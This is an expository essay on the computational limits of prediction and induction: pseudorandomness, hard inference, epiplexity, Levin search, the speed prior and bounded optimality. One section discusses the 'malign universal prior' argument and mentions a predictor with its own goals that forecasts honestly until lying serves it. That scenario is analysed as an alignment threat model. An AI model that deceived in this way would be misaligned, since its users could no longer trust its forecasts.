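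Suppose a forecaster has an ordinary computer and knows the generator's code but not its 128-bit seed. The first 200 bits of output almost certainly determine the seed, but finding it by trial could require testing all 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion billion seeds a second, that would take about 11 trillion years.

| Predictor | Total log loss on a million bits |
|---|---|
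| knows the generator and the seed | 0 |
| knows the generator, has unlimited time | about 128 |
| ideal predictor | about 2,100, plus a constant |
| any feasible predictor, if the generator is secure | close to 1,000,000 |

A generator is secure if no feasible program can tell its output from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing, when someone picks the seed at random. In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that this is equivalent to saying that no feasible program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Finzi and colleagues turn security into a bound on log loss. If ε is the largest advantage that any feasible test has, a feasible predictor's expected loss on n bits is more than n − 2 − nε. For a million bits and an advantage of one in a million, that is 999,997 bits. (The theorem is about polynomial time and seeds of growing length, so a fixed 128-bit seed only illustrates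 it.)

The generator is fast, so the difficulty is finding the right program, not running it. A prior that penalised slow programs would not help.

Nobody has proved that any such generator is secure. People trust ciphers because experts have tried and failed to break them, but experts have later broken some trusted ciphers.

In 1992 Noam Nisan described a generator that needs no such assumption, provided that the observer has little memory. It starts with a random block of bits x and a list of randomly chosen scrambling functions h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The first round gives x, h₁(x). Each later round doubles the output by repeating the whole pattern from a scrambled starting block, so two rounds give x, h₁(x), h₂(x), h₁(h₂(x)). Suppose the blocks have 100 bits and each function has the form ax + b, in an arithmetic with 2^100 numbers. Each function takes 200 bits to specify, and twenty rounds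 stretch a seed of 4,100 bits to about 105 million. Nisan proved that an observer who reads the output once from beginning to end, and whose memory is a small enough fraction of a block, can hardly tell it from coin tosses.

An observer with a few thousand bits of memory can easily tell this string from a random one. The first four blocks contain two examples of what h₁ does, which is normally enough to solve for a and b. After that she can predict every second block perfectly. The same string is random for one observer and half predictable for another, and neither claim depends on an unproved conjecture.

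Nisan's work was a step towards showing that programs with very little memory gain nothing from random bits. OpenAI posted a proof of this in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

### Inference in Bayesian networks

Considering fewer hypotheses than "every program" does not necessarily avoid these problems. Programs for medical diagnosis, for instance, often use a Bayesian network, in which each variable depends on a few others with stated probabilities. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no variables may need fewer than ten thousand numbers to specify, but the variables have 2^1000 possible combinations, and the obvious way to calculate a probability is to sum over all of them.

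Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not-C".

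Cooper showed how to write any 3-SAT problem as a Bayesian network. Each variable becomes a fair coin toss, each clause becomes a node that is true if the tosses satisfy it, and a final node is true if all the clauses are. With n variables, the probability that the final node is true is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so anyone who could calculate it exactly would know whether the problem has a solution.

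No polynomial-time method can do exact inference on every network unless P = NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 24 November 2026, when Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident they differ. He had raised his confidence by one percentage point after Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

With 30 variables and one solution, the probability in Cooper's network is about one in a billion, so an estimate of zero would be accurate enough for most purposes. But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating a conditional probability, such as the chance of a disease given a test result, is NP-hard even if the estimate may be wrong by anything less than one half.

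Suppose we estimate the probability that A is true, given that Cooper's final node is true. The exact probability is 1 if every solution makes A true and 0 if every solution makes A false, so an error below one half is enough to distinguish these cases. If A is true in some solutions and false in others, either value works. We set A to true if the estimate is above one half and to false otherwise, then do the same for B with A fixed, and so on. If the problem has a solution, this procedure finds one.

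The theorem doesn't cover probabilities without observed evidence, which are easy to estimate by simulation. About 18,000 random runs of a network are enough to estimate such a probability to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Simulation becomes difficult when there is observed evidence and it is unlikely. If the evidence has a probability of one in a billion, only about one run in a billion will match it.

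Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij applied such results to cognitive science in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). Critics had said that Bayesian models of the mind require too much computation, and modellers had replied that brains only approximate the calculation. Kwisthout and his colleagues pointed out that the approximation is also intractable, so the proposed methods still need exponential time in the worst case. They didn't deny that brains might use these methods, but said that to answer the critics, a modeller has to name restrictions that make the problem tractable.

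Several restrictions on the network make inference fast. If the network is a tree, exact inference takes time proportional to its size. More generally, standard methods group the variables into overlapping clusters and keep a table for each. If no cluster has more than ten yes-or-no variables, each table has at most 1,024 entries, and a thousand tables have at most about a million. The treewidth is the size of the largest cluster in the best possible grouping, minus one. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that sampling is fast for networks with few observed variables and no probabilities close to 0 or 1.

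In 2010 Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag proved that no method can handle arbitrary networks of high treewidth in polynomial time unless the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than 0. OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, and Anthropic published a proof soon after.

The 2010 theorem therefore remains true but no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, as Fortnow noted about such results in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm also does not speed up inference in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby are unaffected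 because they assume only that P ≠ NP.

### Hard cases and typical cases

An NP-hardness proof shows that some cases are hard, but those cases may be rare. Fortnow wrote in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that good tools can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-hard problems such as 3-SAT and route planning. Cooper's proof uses networks built from logic puzzles, and a hospital's network may look quite different.

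Showing that prediction is hard in typical cases requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, usually that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to undo for most inputs. The best-known candidate is multiplying two large primes, which factoring would undo. A one-way function lets someone who starts with the answer create a problem that is hard for others. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that any one-way function can be turned into a secure pseudorandom generator.

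Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant applied the same idea to learning from examples, in work first presented in 1989. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore make as many training examples as she likes by encrypting random bits and recording each encrypted message with its bit. The rule that connects them is decryption, which a fairly small circuit can carry out. A learning program that could predict the bits in new messages even slightly better than by guessing would break the encryption.

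Kearns and Valiant concluded that, if problems such as factoring are hard, no polynomial-time method can learn all Boolean formulas, all finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states) or all shallow networks of threshold units. The result holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes. But it requires the learner to succeed on every distribution of examples, including ones that a cryptographer chose, so it doesn't show that such networks are hard to train on photographs.

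Researchers have found it much harder to base such results on P ≠ NP. They have proved that learning is NP-hard when the learner's hypothesis must be short or take a restricted form. But Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that a general proof would also settle a famous open question, by showing that NP problems are hard on average if they are hard in the worst case. This applies at least to learning from examples that a small circuit can generate.

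### Universal prediction or secret codes

A time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor stops each program after T steps. Its probabilities are computable because only finitely many programs can be read in T steps, and a computer can run them all. This does not establish whether anyone can estimate the probabilities in a reasonable time.

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, answered that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". If one-way functions exist, so do secure pseudorandom generators, as in the earlier example, and no feasible method can predict their output. Suppose instead that no one-way functions exist. Then we can usually work backward from a string to programs that print it. To estimate how many such programs there are, we add random restrictions that each rule out about half of those remaining,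 until the search finds none. If that takes about 20 restrictions, there were about a million programs. The ratio of these estimates for two possible continuations of a string gives the forecast odds between them.

The 1990 paper left the details for a final version. Hirahara and Nanashima say that it didn't state the result about universal prediction exactly, and that other researchers didn't understand its ideas well for a long time. They proved a precise version in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). In their setting, a short random program outputs a second, possibly long program, which generates the data. If there are no one-way functions, a polynomial-time predictor succeeds on most data generated this way. It may fail for particular second programs, and its running time can be exponential in the worst case.

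If secure codes exist, no feasible method can come close to the ideal predictor on everything that short, fast programs print, even in typical cases. Anyone who built a feasible universal predictor could also use it to read other people's encrypted messages. But we can't infer much from this about predicting weather records or English prose, because the known hard sequences were designed to be hard. A method could fail on all of them and still predict everything else well.

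A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the matter either. Impagliazzo named several possible worlds that are consistent with current knowledge. Nanashima's *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* explains that in "Heuristica" NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, while in "Pessiland" they are hard on average but there are no one-way functions. Pessiland is usually considered the worst of the worlds because it has neither fast algorithms for NP nor secure codes, but prediction in limited time would still be possible there.

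Limits on memory alone are much easier to handle. Impagliazzo and Levin note that a version of the universal predictor for programs with S bits of memory needs only a constant multiple of S bits of memory. But it may take 2^S steps, so covering programs with 1,000 bits of memory might take 2^1000 steps.

In a 2025 paper, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that a fast way of approximating time-limited Kolmogorov complexity would be enough to predict every efficient process, instead of most of them. Such a method would exist if NP were easy on average. Their predictor runs in polynomial time, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates a sequence of bits, and we want forecasts within 0.1 of the true probabilities on 90% of occasions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their formula gives 10^14 observations. A variant of the method needs about a million, but its running time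 is roughly the tenth power of the generating program's. By the same rough count, even a predictor with unlimited time needs about 100,000 observations.

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any unproved assumption, that a fast predictor with small errors exists for a given source of bits exactly when a fast program can decode the data, one short block at a time, from a file not much longer than the unavoidable randomness. A single family of algorithms predicts well whenever any fast predictor does. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because someone still has to choose how much time to allow, and no choice suits every source. They accept that their algorithm may be too slow to use, since it runs random programs on a universal machine.

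### Structure and noise for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited time can learn from data. The definition covers every program that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate similar data, within a fixed time limit. Each program's score is its length in bits plus its expected log loss. Epiplexity is the length of the program with the lowest score. That program's expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks like noise to the observer.

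An invented example shows how the split depends on time. Suppose that three programs compete to describe a million bits.

| Program | Time needed | Length | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats every bit as a coin toss | 1 second | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| uses a catalogue of common patterns | 1 hour | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 |
| simulates the source exactly | 1,000 years | 500 | 0 | 500 |

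With a limit of one minute, the epiplexity is 50 bits and everything else is noise, while with a limit of one day it is 20,000 bits. With unlimited time it falls to 500 bits, because the observer no longer needs the catalogue. A limited observer may therefore have to learn a much longer description than an unlimited one.

If the pseudorandom generator is secure, the best feasible program treats every bit of its output as a coin toss. The time-bounded entropy is then close to a million bits and the epiplexity is a small constant, as for real coin tosses. But the time-limited Kolmogorov complexity of the same string is at most about 2,100 bits, because the generator runs quickly and the definition does not count the work of finding the seed.

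Finzi and colleagues use their measure to explain three apparent paradoxes. In the standard theories of information, a deterministic calculation can add at most the few bits needed to describe it. Yet AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Those theories assume an observer who has already worked out all the consequences of the rules. For an observer with limited time, computation can create information, as when the pseudorandom generator turns 128 bits of entropy into nearly a million.

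An experiment tested whether computation can create structure by training language models on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. All the rules are equally short, but the results differed greatly. Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns, which the models learned almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked like noise. On rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high.

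The order of the data can also matter to an observer with limited time. In standard theory it doesn't, since learning X and then Y gives as much information in total as learning Y and then X. But a computer given two primes can predict their product with no loss, while a computer given only the product may have to guess the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists for any one-way function that rearranges the strings of a given length. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when a time-limited version of the symmetry between the two orders fails on average.

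In one chess experiment, one model read the moves of each game and then the final position, while another read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task was harder, and that model had both a higher loss and a higher measured epiplexity. After further training, the two models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the second was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that a model can learn more from a harder prediction task, although it is a single comparison.

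The remaining paradox is that a model trained to predict data can learn things that weren't in the process that generated the data. For example, a novelist can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version from random sequences of eight symbols. Each sequence came with a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, with some columns missing. The models learned to use the columns they were given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, though the program that generated the data never estimated anything. Measured epiplexity was higher when some columns were missing than when all or none were.

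The fall in the last row of the invented table also occurred in an experiment. With rule 54, one kind of network predicted the automaton's final row directly and another worked through the intermediate rows. At low computing budgets the direct network did better, and its epiplexity grew with the budget, presumably because it learned more of the moving patterns that the rule creates. Above a certain budget the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be unusual for natural data, where a short exact simulation is rarely feasible.

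They also compared kinds of natural data, using models with up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact shade of each pixel. The high epiplexity of text may help explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks.

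These measurements are less secure than the definition. Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers considered only neural networks and estimated how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. Their quick method adds up how far the loss at each point in training exceeds the final loss. It usually gives a figure several times larger than their more rigorous method does, though both mostly rank datasets the same way. The quick method also relies on the symmetry between orders of data, which fails when time is limited.

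The theory guarantees very little structure. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and the networks appeared to learn far more than that from real text. High epiplexity also doesn't show that the structure is useful for any particular task, since a model can learn a great deal about chess openings without getting better at translation.

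## Theories that charge for computation

Solomonoff induction and AIXI ignore running time. A theory that accounts for it is only slightly longer, even though real machines and deadlines are messy. Researchers have stated several such theories in a line or two, and some are computable. But most are far too slow to use, and the others leave the hardest work to the reasoner's designer.

### Levin search

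In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method for solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is one such problem, because a single multiplication shows whether two numbers are factors of a third. Levin's method runs every possible program in parallel and checks each program's output. A program of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computer's time, so each extra bit halves its share. The search stops at the first answer that passes the check.

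If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks the answer in t seconds, Levin search finds it in at most about 2^ℓ × t seconds. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem. So anyone can use Levin search to write a factoring program that is as fast as the best possible one, up to a fixed multiple, without knowing the best one.

The fixed multiple makes the method useless for all but the shortest programs. Levin search can find a program that nobody knows in advance, but each bit of the program's length doubles the search time. If the solution is a 100-bit program, about as long as a twelve-letter word, that runs in one second, Levin search takes about 2^100 seconds to find it. That is 4 × 10^22 years, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

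Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, discusses an even simpler version, which puts all programs in a numbered list. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. This version is slower than Levin search by at most a fixed factor, because Levin search is itself a program on the list. Theorists who ignore constants would therefore call the two methods equally fast, even if the factor were enormous. If Levin search were program 1,000, for example, it would get only one step in 2^1000, and the factor would be about 10^301.

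### The fastest and shortest program

Levin search doesn't suit problems like matrix multiplication, where checking an answer may take about as long as finding it. Hutter designed a procedure for any well-defined problem. It starts from a correct program, however slow, and does three things at once:

1. With a tenth of the computer's time, it goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a stated time limit.
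2. With another tenth, it calculates those time limits for the input it has to deal with.
3. With the rest, it runs the program that has the lowest limit found so far.

Take any rival program that someone could prove correct. If the rival's proved time limit on input x is t(x), and calculating that limit takes s(x) steps, Hutter's procedure needs at most

5 t(x) + d s(x) + c

steps, where c and d depend on the rival but not on x. Time limits are usually quick to calculate, so on large enough inputs the procedure is at most about five times slower than the rival. If there is a way to multiply matrices in about n² log n steps, with a proof that it works, Hutter's procedure already achieves nearly that speed for large enough n, although nobody knows the method.

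The constant c is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, that is around 10^309 steps. The procedure can save the proofs it has found, so it has to take these steps only once, but even that is infeasible.

Hutter also showed that a single program can be nearly the shortest and nearly the fastest for a given problem. The program combines his procedure with the shortest program that provably solves the problem. This adds only a fixed number of bits, and on large inputs the running time is within a factor of about five of that of any other program that provably solves the problem. The objection to Kosoy is that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, but Hutter's result shows that they don't have to get longer either, in the limit of large inputs. However, Hutter's short program has to search for the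 fast method that a long program already contains, and the search takes time exponential in the length of the proof. The objection therefore still applies to programs that people can use.

Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, even if we ignore constant factors. For one of the problems Blum constructed, for every program that takes t steps, there is another that takes only about log t steps on all but finitely many inputs, so the sequence of faster programs never ends. This doesn't contradict Hutter's result, because his procedure considers only programs with proofs of correctness and speed. The faster programs in Blum's sequence get longer and longer, and no algorithm can generate the sequence.

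AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, applies a similar idea to action. It considers every program of at most l bits that, within t steps, chooses an action and estimates the reward it will earn. A preliminary search keeps only programs with a proof that they never overestimate this reward. In each cycle, AIXItl runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it does at least as well as any agent that meets the same conditions. Each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps. With programs of 100 bits that each run for a second, one cycle would again take 4 × 10^22 years. The limits l and t apply to the agents AIXItl is compared with, while AIXItl itself uses about 2^l times as much computation as any of them.

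### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist and then a colleague of Hutter's, used Levin's idea to change the prior. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) proposed that all the data that take more than t steps to compute should have a total prior probability inversely proportional to t. Schmidhuber applied this prior to the whole universe and concluded that the probability that it will last 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^(−n). For a thousand times as long, that is at most about one chance in a thousand. He also concluded that apparently random events, such as radioactive decay, must follow a hidden pattern that a short and fast program generates. Physicists haven't found such a pattern.

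Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that is almost as short as Solomonoff's formula:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Take the earlier toy case with the lengths exchanged, so that a 10-bit program needs 10^30 steps and a 12-bit program needs ten. Solomonoff's formula gives the slow program four times the weight of the fast one. The speed prior gives the fast program about 2.5 × 10^28 times the weight of the slow one.

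For ordinary programs the penalty for running time is small, because it depends on the logarithm of that time. If a program of ℓ bits prints the data in t steps, the speed prior's total log loss is at most ℓ + log t. Suppose a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print n bits. On the first million bits, the speed prior loses at most 1,040 bits, compared with at most 1,000 for Solomonoff's predictor. Ten times as much data adds fewer than seven bits to the speed prior's limit. Filan and colleagues also cover data that involve chance. If a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, a forecaster who uses the speed prior makes, on average, at most about √(n log n) more errors in n guesses, up to a constant factor, than one who knows those probabilities.

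A computer can calculate S(x) to any desired precision, but Filan and colleagues use a version of Putnam's argument to prove that no program can do so in polynomial time. If one could, a polynomial-time program could also generate a sequence on which every guess is wrong, but the loss bound allows only about log n errors on such a sequence. The best method they found takes doubly exponential time. If the number of steps grows like 2^(2^n), ten bits of data require about 10^308 steps.

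Schmidhuber's original version is faster to compute. It takes exponential time in general, but only polynomial time on any sequence that a polynomial-time program prints. The polynomial includes a factor of about 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of that program in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60. The seed of a pseudorandom sequence counts towards ℓ, so the result doesn't help predict one. Filan and colleagues could not prove that this version predicts well when the data involve chance, and suspected that it doesn't.

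In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk described a predictor that runs in polynomial time. Its user must set limits on the running time and description length of the hypotheses it considers, and it has no guarantee for data that need hypotheses beyond those limits. The speed prior requires no such limits, but calculating it would take too much computation to be practical.

### Civilisations inside the universal prior

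Solomonoff's formula gives a short program the same weight whether it stops at once or simulates a universe for billions of years. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could corrupt the ideal predictor's forecasts. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose people make important decisions with the ideal predictor, using data from a camera.
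2. A program that produces these data by simulating our universe must specify the laws of physics, and also which camera to read, where and when. That takes a lot of bits.
3. Other short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Very simple rules may be enough, such as those of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off.
4. Some of the inhabitants may realise that people in other universes use such a predictor, and may want to influence their decisions. They could work out what the camera records and reproduce it somewhere in their own universe where a short program would be likely to read it.
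5. The programs that read from such places would predict the camera correctly for years and keep their weight. Then, just before a crucial decision, the inhabitants could change the data.

Christiano thought it plausible that such civilisations start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the relevant weight, equivalent to a penalty of only 20 to 30 bits. If specifying the camera directly took 60 bits more than going through another civilisation, the civilisation's version would have about 10^18 times the weight of the direct one.

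One critic replied that the inhabitants cannot know which part of their universe a program prints, or in what code. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally short one prints a 0 when that cell is on. Christiano had expected the inhabitants to find the simplest ways of reading data out of their universe and to use several at once, but they would still have to guess.

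Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AIXI, was also sceptical. He calls the universe with the camera Predictoria and the universe with the simulators Adversaria. For someone in Predictoria, Adversaria matters only if she might be living in one of its simulations. That hypothesis seemed to need everything the ordinary one needs, plus the simulators. Different simulators might also push the forecasts in different directions, and every year without interference makes interference less likely.

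In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he came to find the argument plausible. Solomonoff's formula doesn't assume that the data come from a sensor that somebody is using. Under the prior, the data could describe the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The ordinary hypothesis therefore needs bits to specify an inhabited planet and a device connected to a decision-maker. The simulators only care about decision-makers, so the hypothesis that includes them needs no extra bits for most of this information. It is unclear whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify Adversaria's laws. The simulators could also run many copies. A trillion simulations, each with the same weight as the real Predictoria, would be equivalent to saving another 40 bits.

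Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. Adversaria must have simple laws, life that evolves fairly early (because late dates take more bits to specify), enormous computing power and inhabitants who care about universes they can never visit. Its inhabitants may also have to coordinate with simulators in other universes, and their hypothesis loses weight whenever they don't interfere with an important decision. Nobody has proved a theorem for or against the argument, and the answer depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate.

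Penalizing running time changes the comparison a great deal. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations. Under the speed prior, a program that ran for that many steps would receive a penalty of about 400 bits. That penalty would easily cancel a saving of 60 bits if the honest alternative were fast. But an honest program that simulated our own universe from the beginning would receive a similar penalty. As one reader of Wyeth's essay pointed out, a time limit usually rules out our own universe as a hypothesis.

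The programs that remain are fast approximations, more like weather models than complete simulations of physics. Another reader was happy with that, since most of science outside particle physics consists of finding good approximations. But the first reader worried that some fast predictors might be reasoners with goals of their own, and that such a program could predict honestly until lying served its goals. The regret bound doesn't exclude this, because it limits only the total loss. A limit of 1,000 bits, for example, allows fifty forecasts that each give the true outcome a probability of one in a million.

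In another online discussion, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant argued that the simulated agents would have to understand the predictor well enough to manipulate it, while using much less computing power than it does. A second replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency, but agreed that the malign program must be faster than the predictor that runs it. A civilisation that has to evolve from scratch seems very unlikely to be fast enough, though a compact program with goals might be. A time penalty therefore seems to deal with the strangest version of the argument, but not with the more ordinary risk that a search for good predictors will find an untrustworthy one.

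### Depth and stored work

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, measures running time but does not treat it as evidence against a hypothesis. In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, Bennett (2018) prefers the most economical explanation even if deriving the facts from it takes very many steps. He uses the length of that derivation to define an object's logical depth, which is roughly the running time of its shortest program.

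A long row of 1s is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because the shortest program that prints it is little more than a copy of it. A complete table of chess endgames is deep, because the rules of chess determine every entry but working them all out takes a vast amount of computation.

Bennett defines the depth of x at significance s as the number of steps taken by the fastest program that outputs x and can't be compressed by s bits or more. A program can be compressed by s bits if another program, s bits shorter, prints its code. If an object has a depth of a trillion steps at significance 100, any program that produces it faster can be compressed by at least 100 bits. Unpacking the compressed version and running the result also produces the object, so the fast program must be at least about 100 bits longer than the object's shortest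 program. Solomonoff's formula therefore gives the fast program at most about 2^(−100) of the shortest program's weight. The speed prior would give more weight to a program exactly 100 bits longer than the shortest one only if the longer program was more than 2^100 times as fast.

Depth can also disappear. Suppose a simple simulated world, with no outside influences, develops complicated patterns from a simple starting point. Its depth increases for a while. But if it runs for an immense time after the patterns have dissolved, stating how many steps have passed takes about as many bits as describing the current state. A program that prints the state directly is then about as short as one that simulates the history, and it runs much faster, so the state is shallow.

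In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, extends Bennett's idea to systems that store the results of earlier work. He measures description length on one fixed universal machine but counts the work done by the system under study. He defines a system's grasp of a task as the levels of performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed allowance of outside information. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by doing a lot of work, which he calls grind.

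In one of his examples, a system has to find the only string of n bits that passes a test. It tries the candidates in order, but a hint can give it the first few bits. With n = 40, the work is as follows when the right string is the last on the list:

| Bits in the hint | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | 1.1 billion |
| 20 | 1 million |
| 40 | 1 |

The string has a short description, "the one that passes the test", but a system that can run only about a million tests needs 20 more bits.

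But a short program isn't always slow. In the cellular automaton called rule 102, each cell's next value is 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 otherwise. Simulating the automaton to find one cell's value 1,024 steps ahead takes 524,800 updates. However, the contributions of the cells in between cancel out, so the answer depends only on whether the cell's starting value differs from that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program that uses this shortcut is as short as the simulation and much faster. Somebody has to discover the shortcut first, and Sunehag calls the work of reaching such a capability its acquisition depth.

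Sunehag applies the same distinction to a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In his terms, the proof improves human grasp only if mathematicians can reuse its ideas to solve related problems with less work.

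Kosoy had hoped for a theory of how ability depends on a program's length and on computing resources. Sunehag's definitions state that relationship exactly and briefly, but they don't predict it for a new system, so someone still has to specify the system and its task, then prove or measure how much work it needs.

### The best program for a given machine

These measures compare programs but don't specify how a limited agent should act. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that such an agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort spent thinking, which he called type II rationality. A chess player, for example, should think for another minute only if the likely improvement in her move is worth a minute on the clock. But estimating the improvement also takes time, so she should first decide how long to spend on the estimate, and before that how long to spend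 on deciding, and so on without end.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by judging whole programs instead of individual thoughts. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs

p* = argmax(p) V(p, M, E)

where p ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected score of p on M in environment E. The world doesn't wait while the program runs, so V already includes the cost of thinking. The best program might calculate how long to think, or it might follow a fixed rule. It doesn't have to justify the choice to itself.

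One of their examples was a machine that sorts mail. Suppose such a machine has three methods of reading an address, which take 0.1, 0.5 and 2 seconds and are right 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. Each letter's deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first second, and at the deadline the machine uses its latest answer.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| quick method only | 63% |
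| medium method only | 45% |
| slow method only | 0% |
| quick, then medium | 71% |

With unlimited time, the slow method would be best, but here it never finishes. The best program runs the quick method first so it has an answer if the deadline comes early. On a machine twenty times as fast, the best program would run all three methods in order and get about 97% right.

A best program always exists if the machine has a finite memory for programs, because there are finitely many to compare. With 1,000 bits of memory, there are about 2^1000. The definition doesn't help anyone find the best one, and it requires the designer to know the environment and to say what counts as success. The designer's time is limited too, so the designer now has to decide how long to think, instead of the agent.

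Russell and Subramanian showed how to find the best arrangement efficiently for some simple kinds of agent, but this is much harder for programs in general. They also defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on hard enough problems, it does at least as well as any rival when its machine is made faster by some fixed factor. That factor is sometimes small. Suppose a method has to know in advance how long it can run, but nobody knows the deadline. We can run it for one second, then two, then four, and so on. Whenever the deadline comes after the first second, the longest completed run has used at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline. A fourfold speedup is feasible in practice, unlike Levin search's factor of 2^100.

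The weaker property still allows the best design for a limited machine to be very different from AIXI. Russell and Subramanian doubted that ideal agents were good starting points. Psychologists have since applied the same approach to people in models they call resource-rational.

### Betting on mathematics

Bounded optimality is a standard for an agent's behaviour and doesn't specify what its beliefs should be like. The usual rules of probability require logical omniscience, so *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that we can't expect a limited reasoner's estimates to obey them.

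Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed another standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A probability of 0.6 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 60 cents. Prices change daily as a separate program proves more and more theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount (summarised in Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017).

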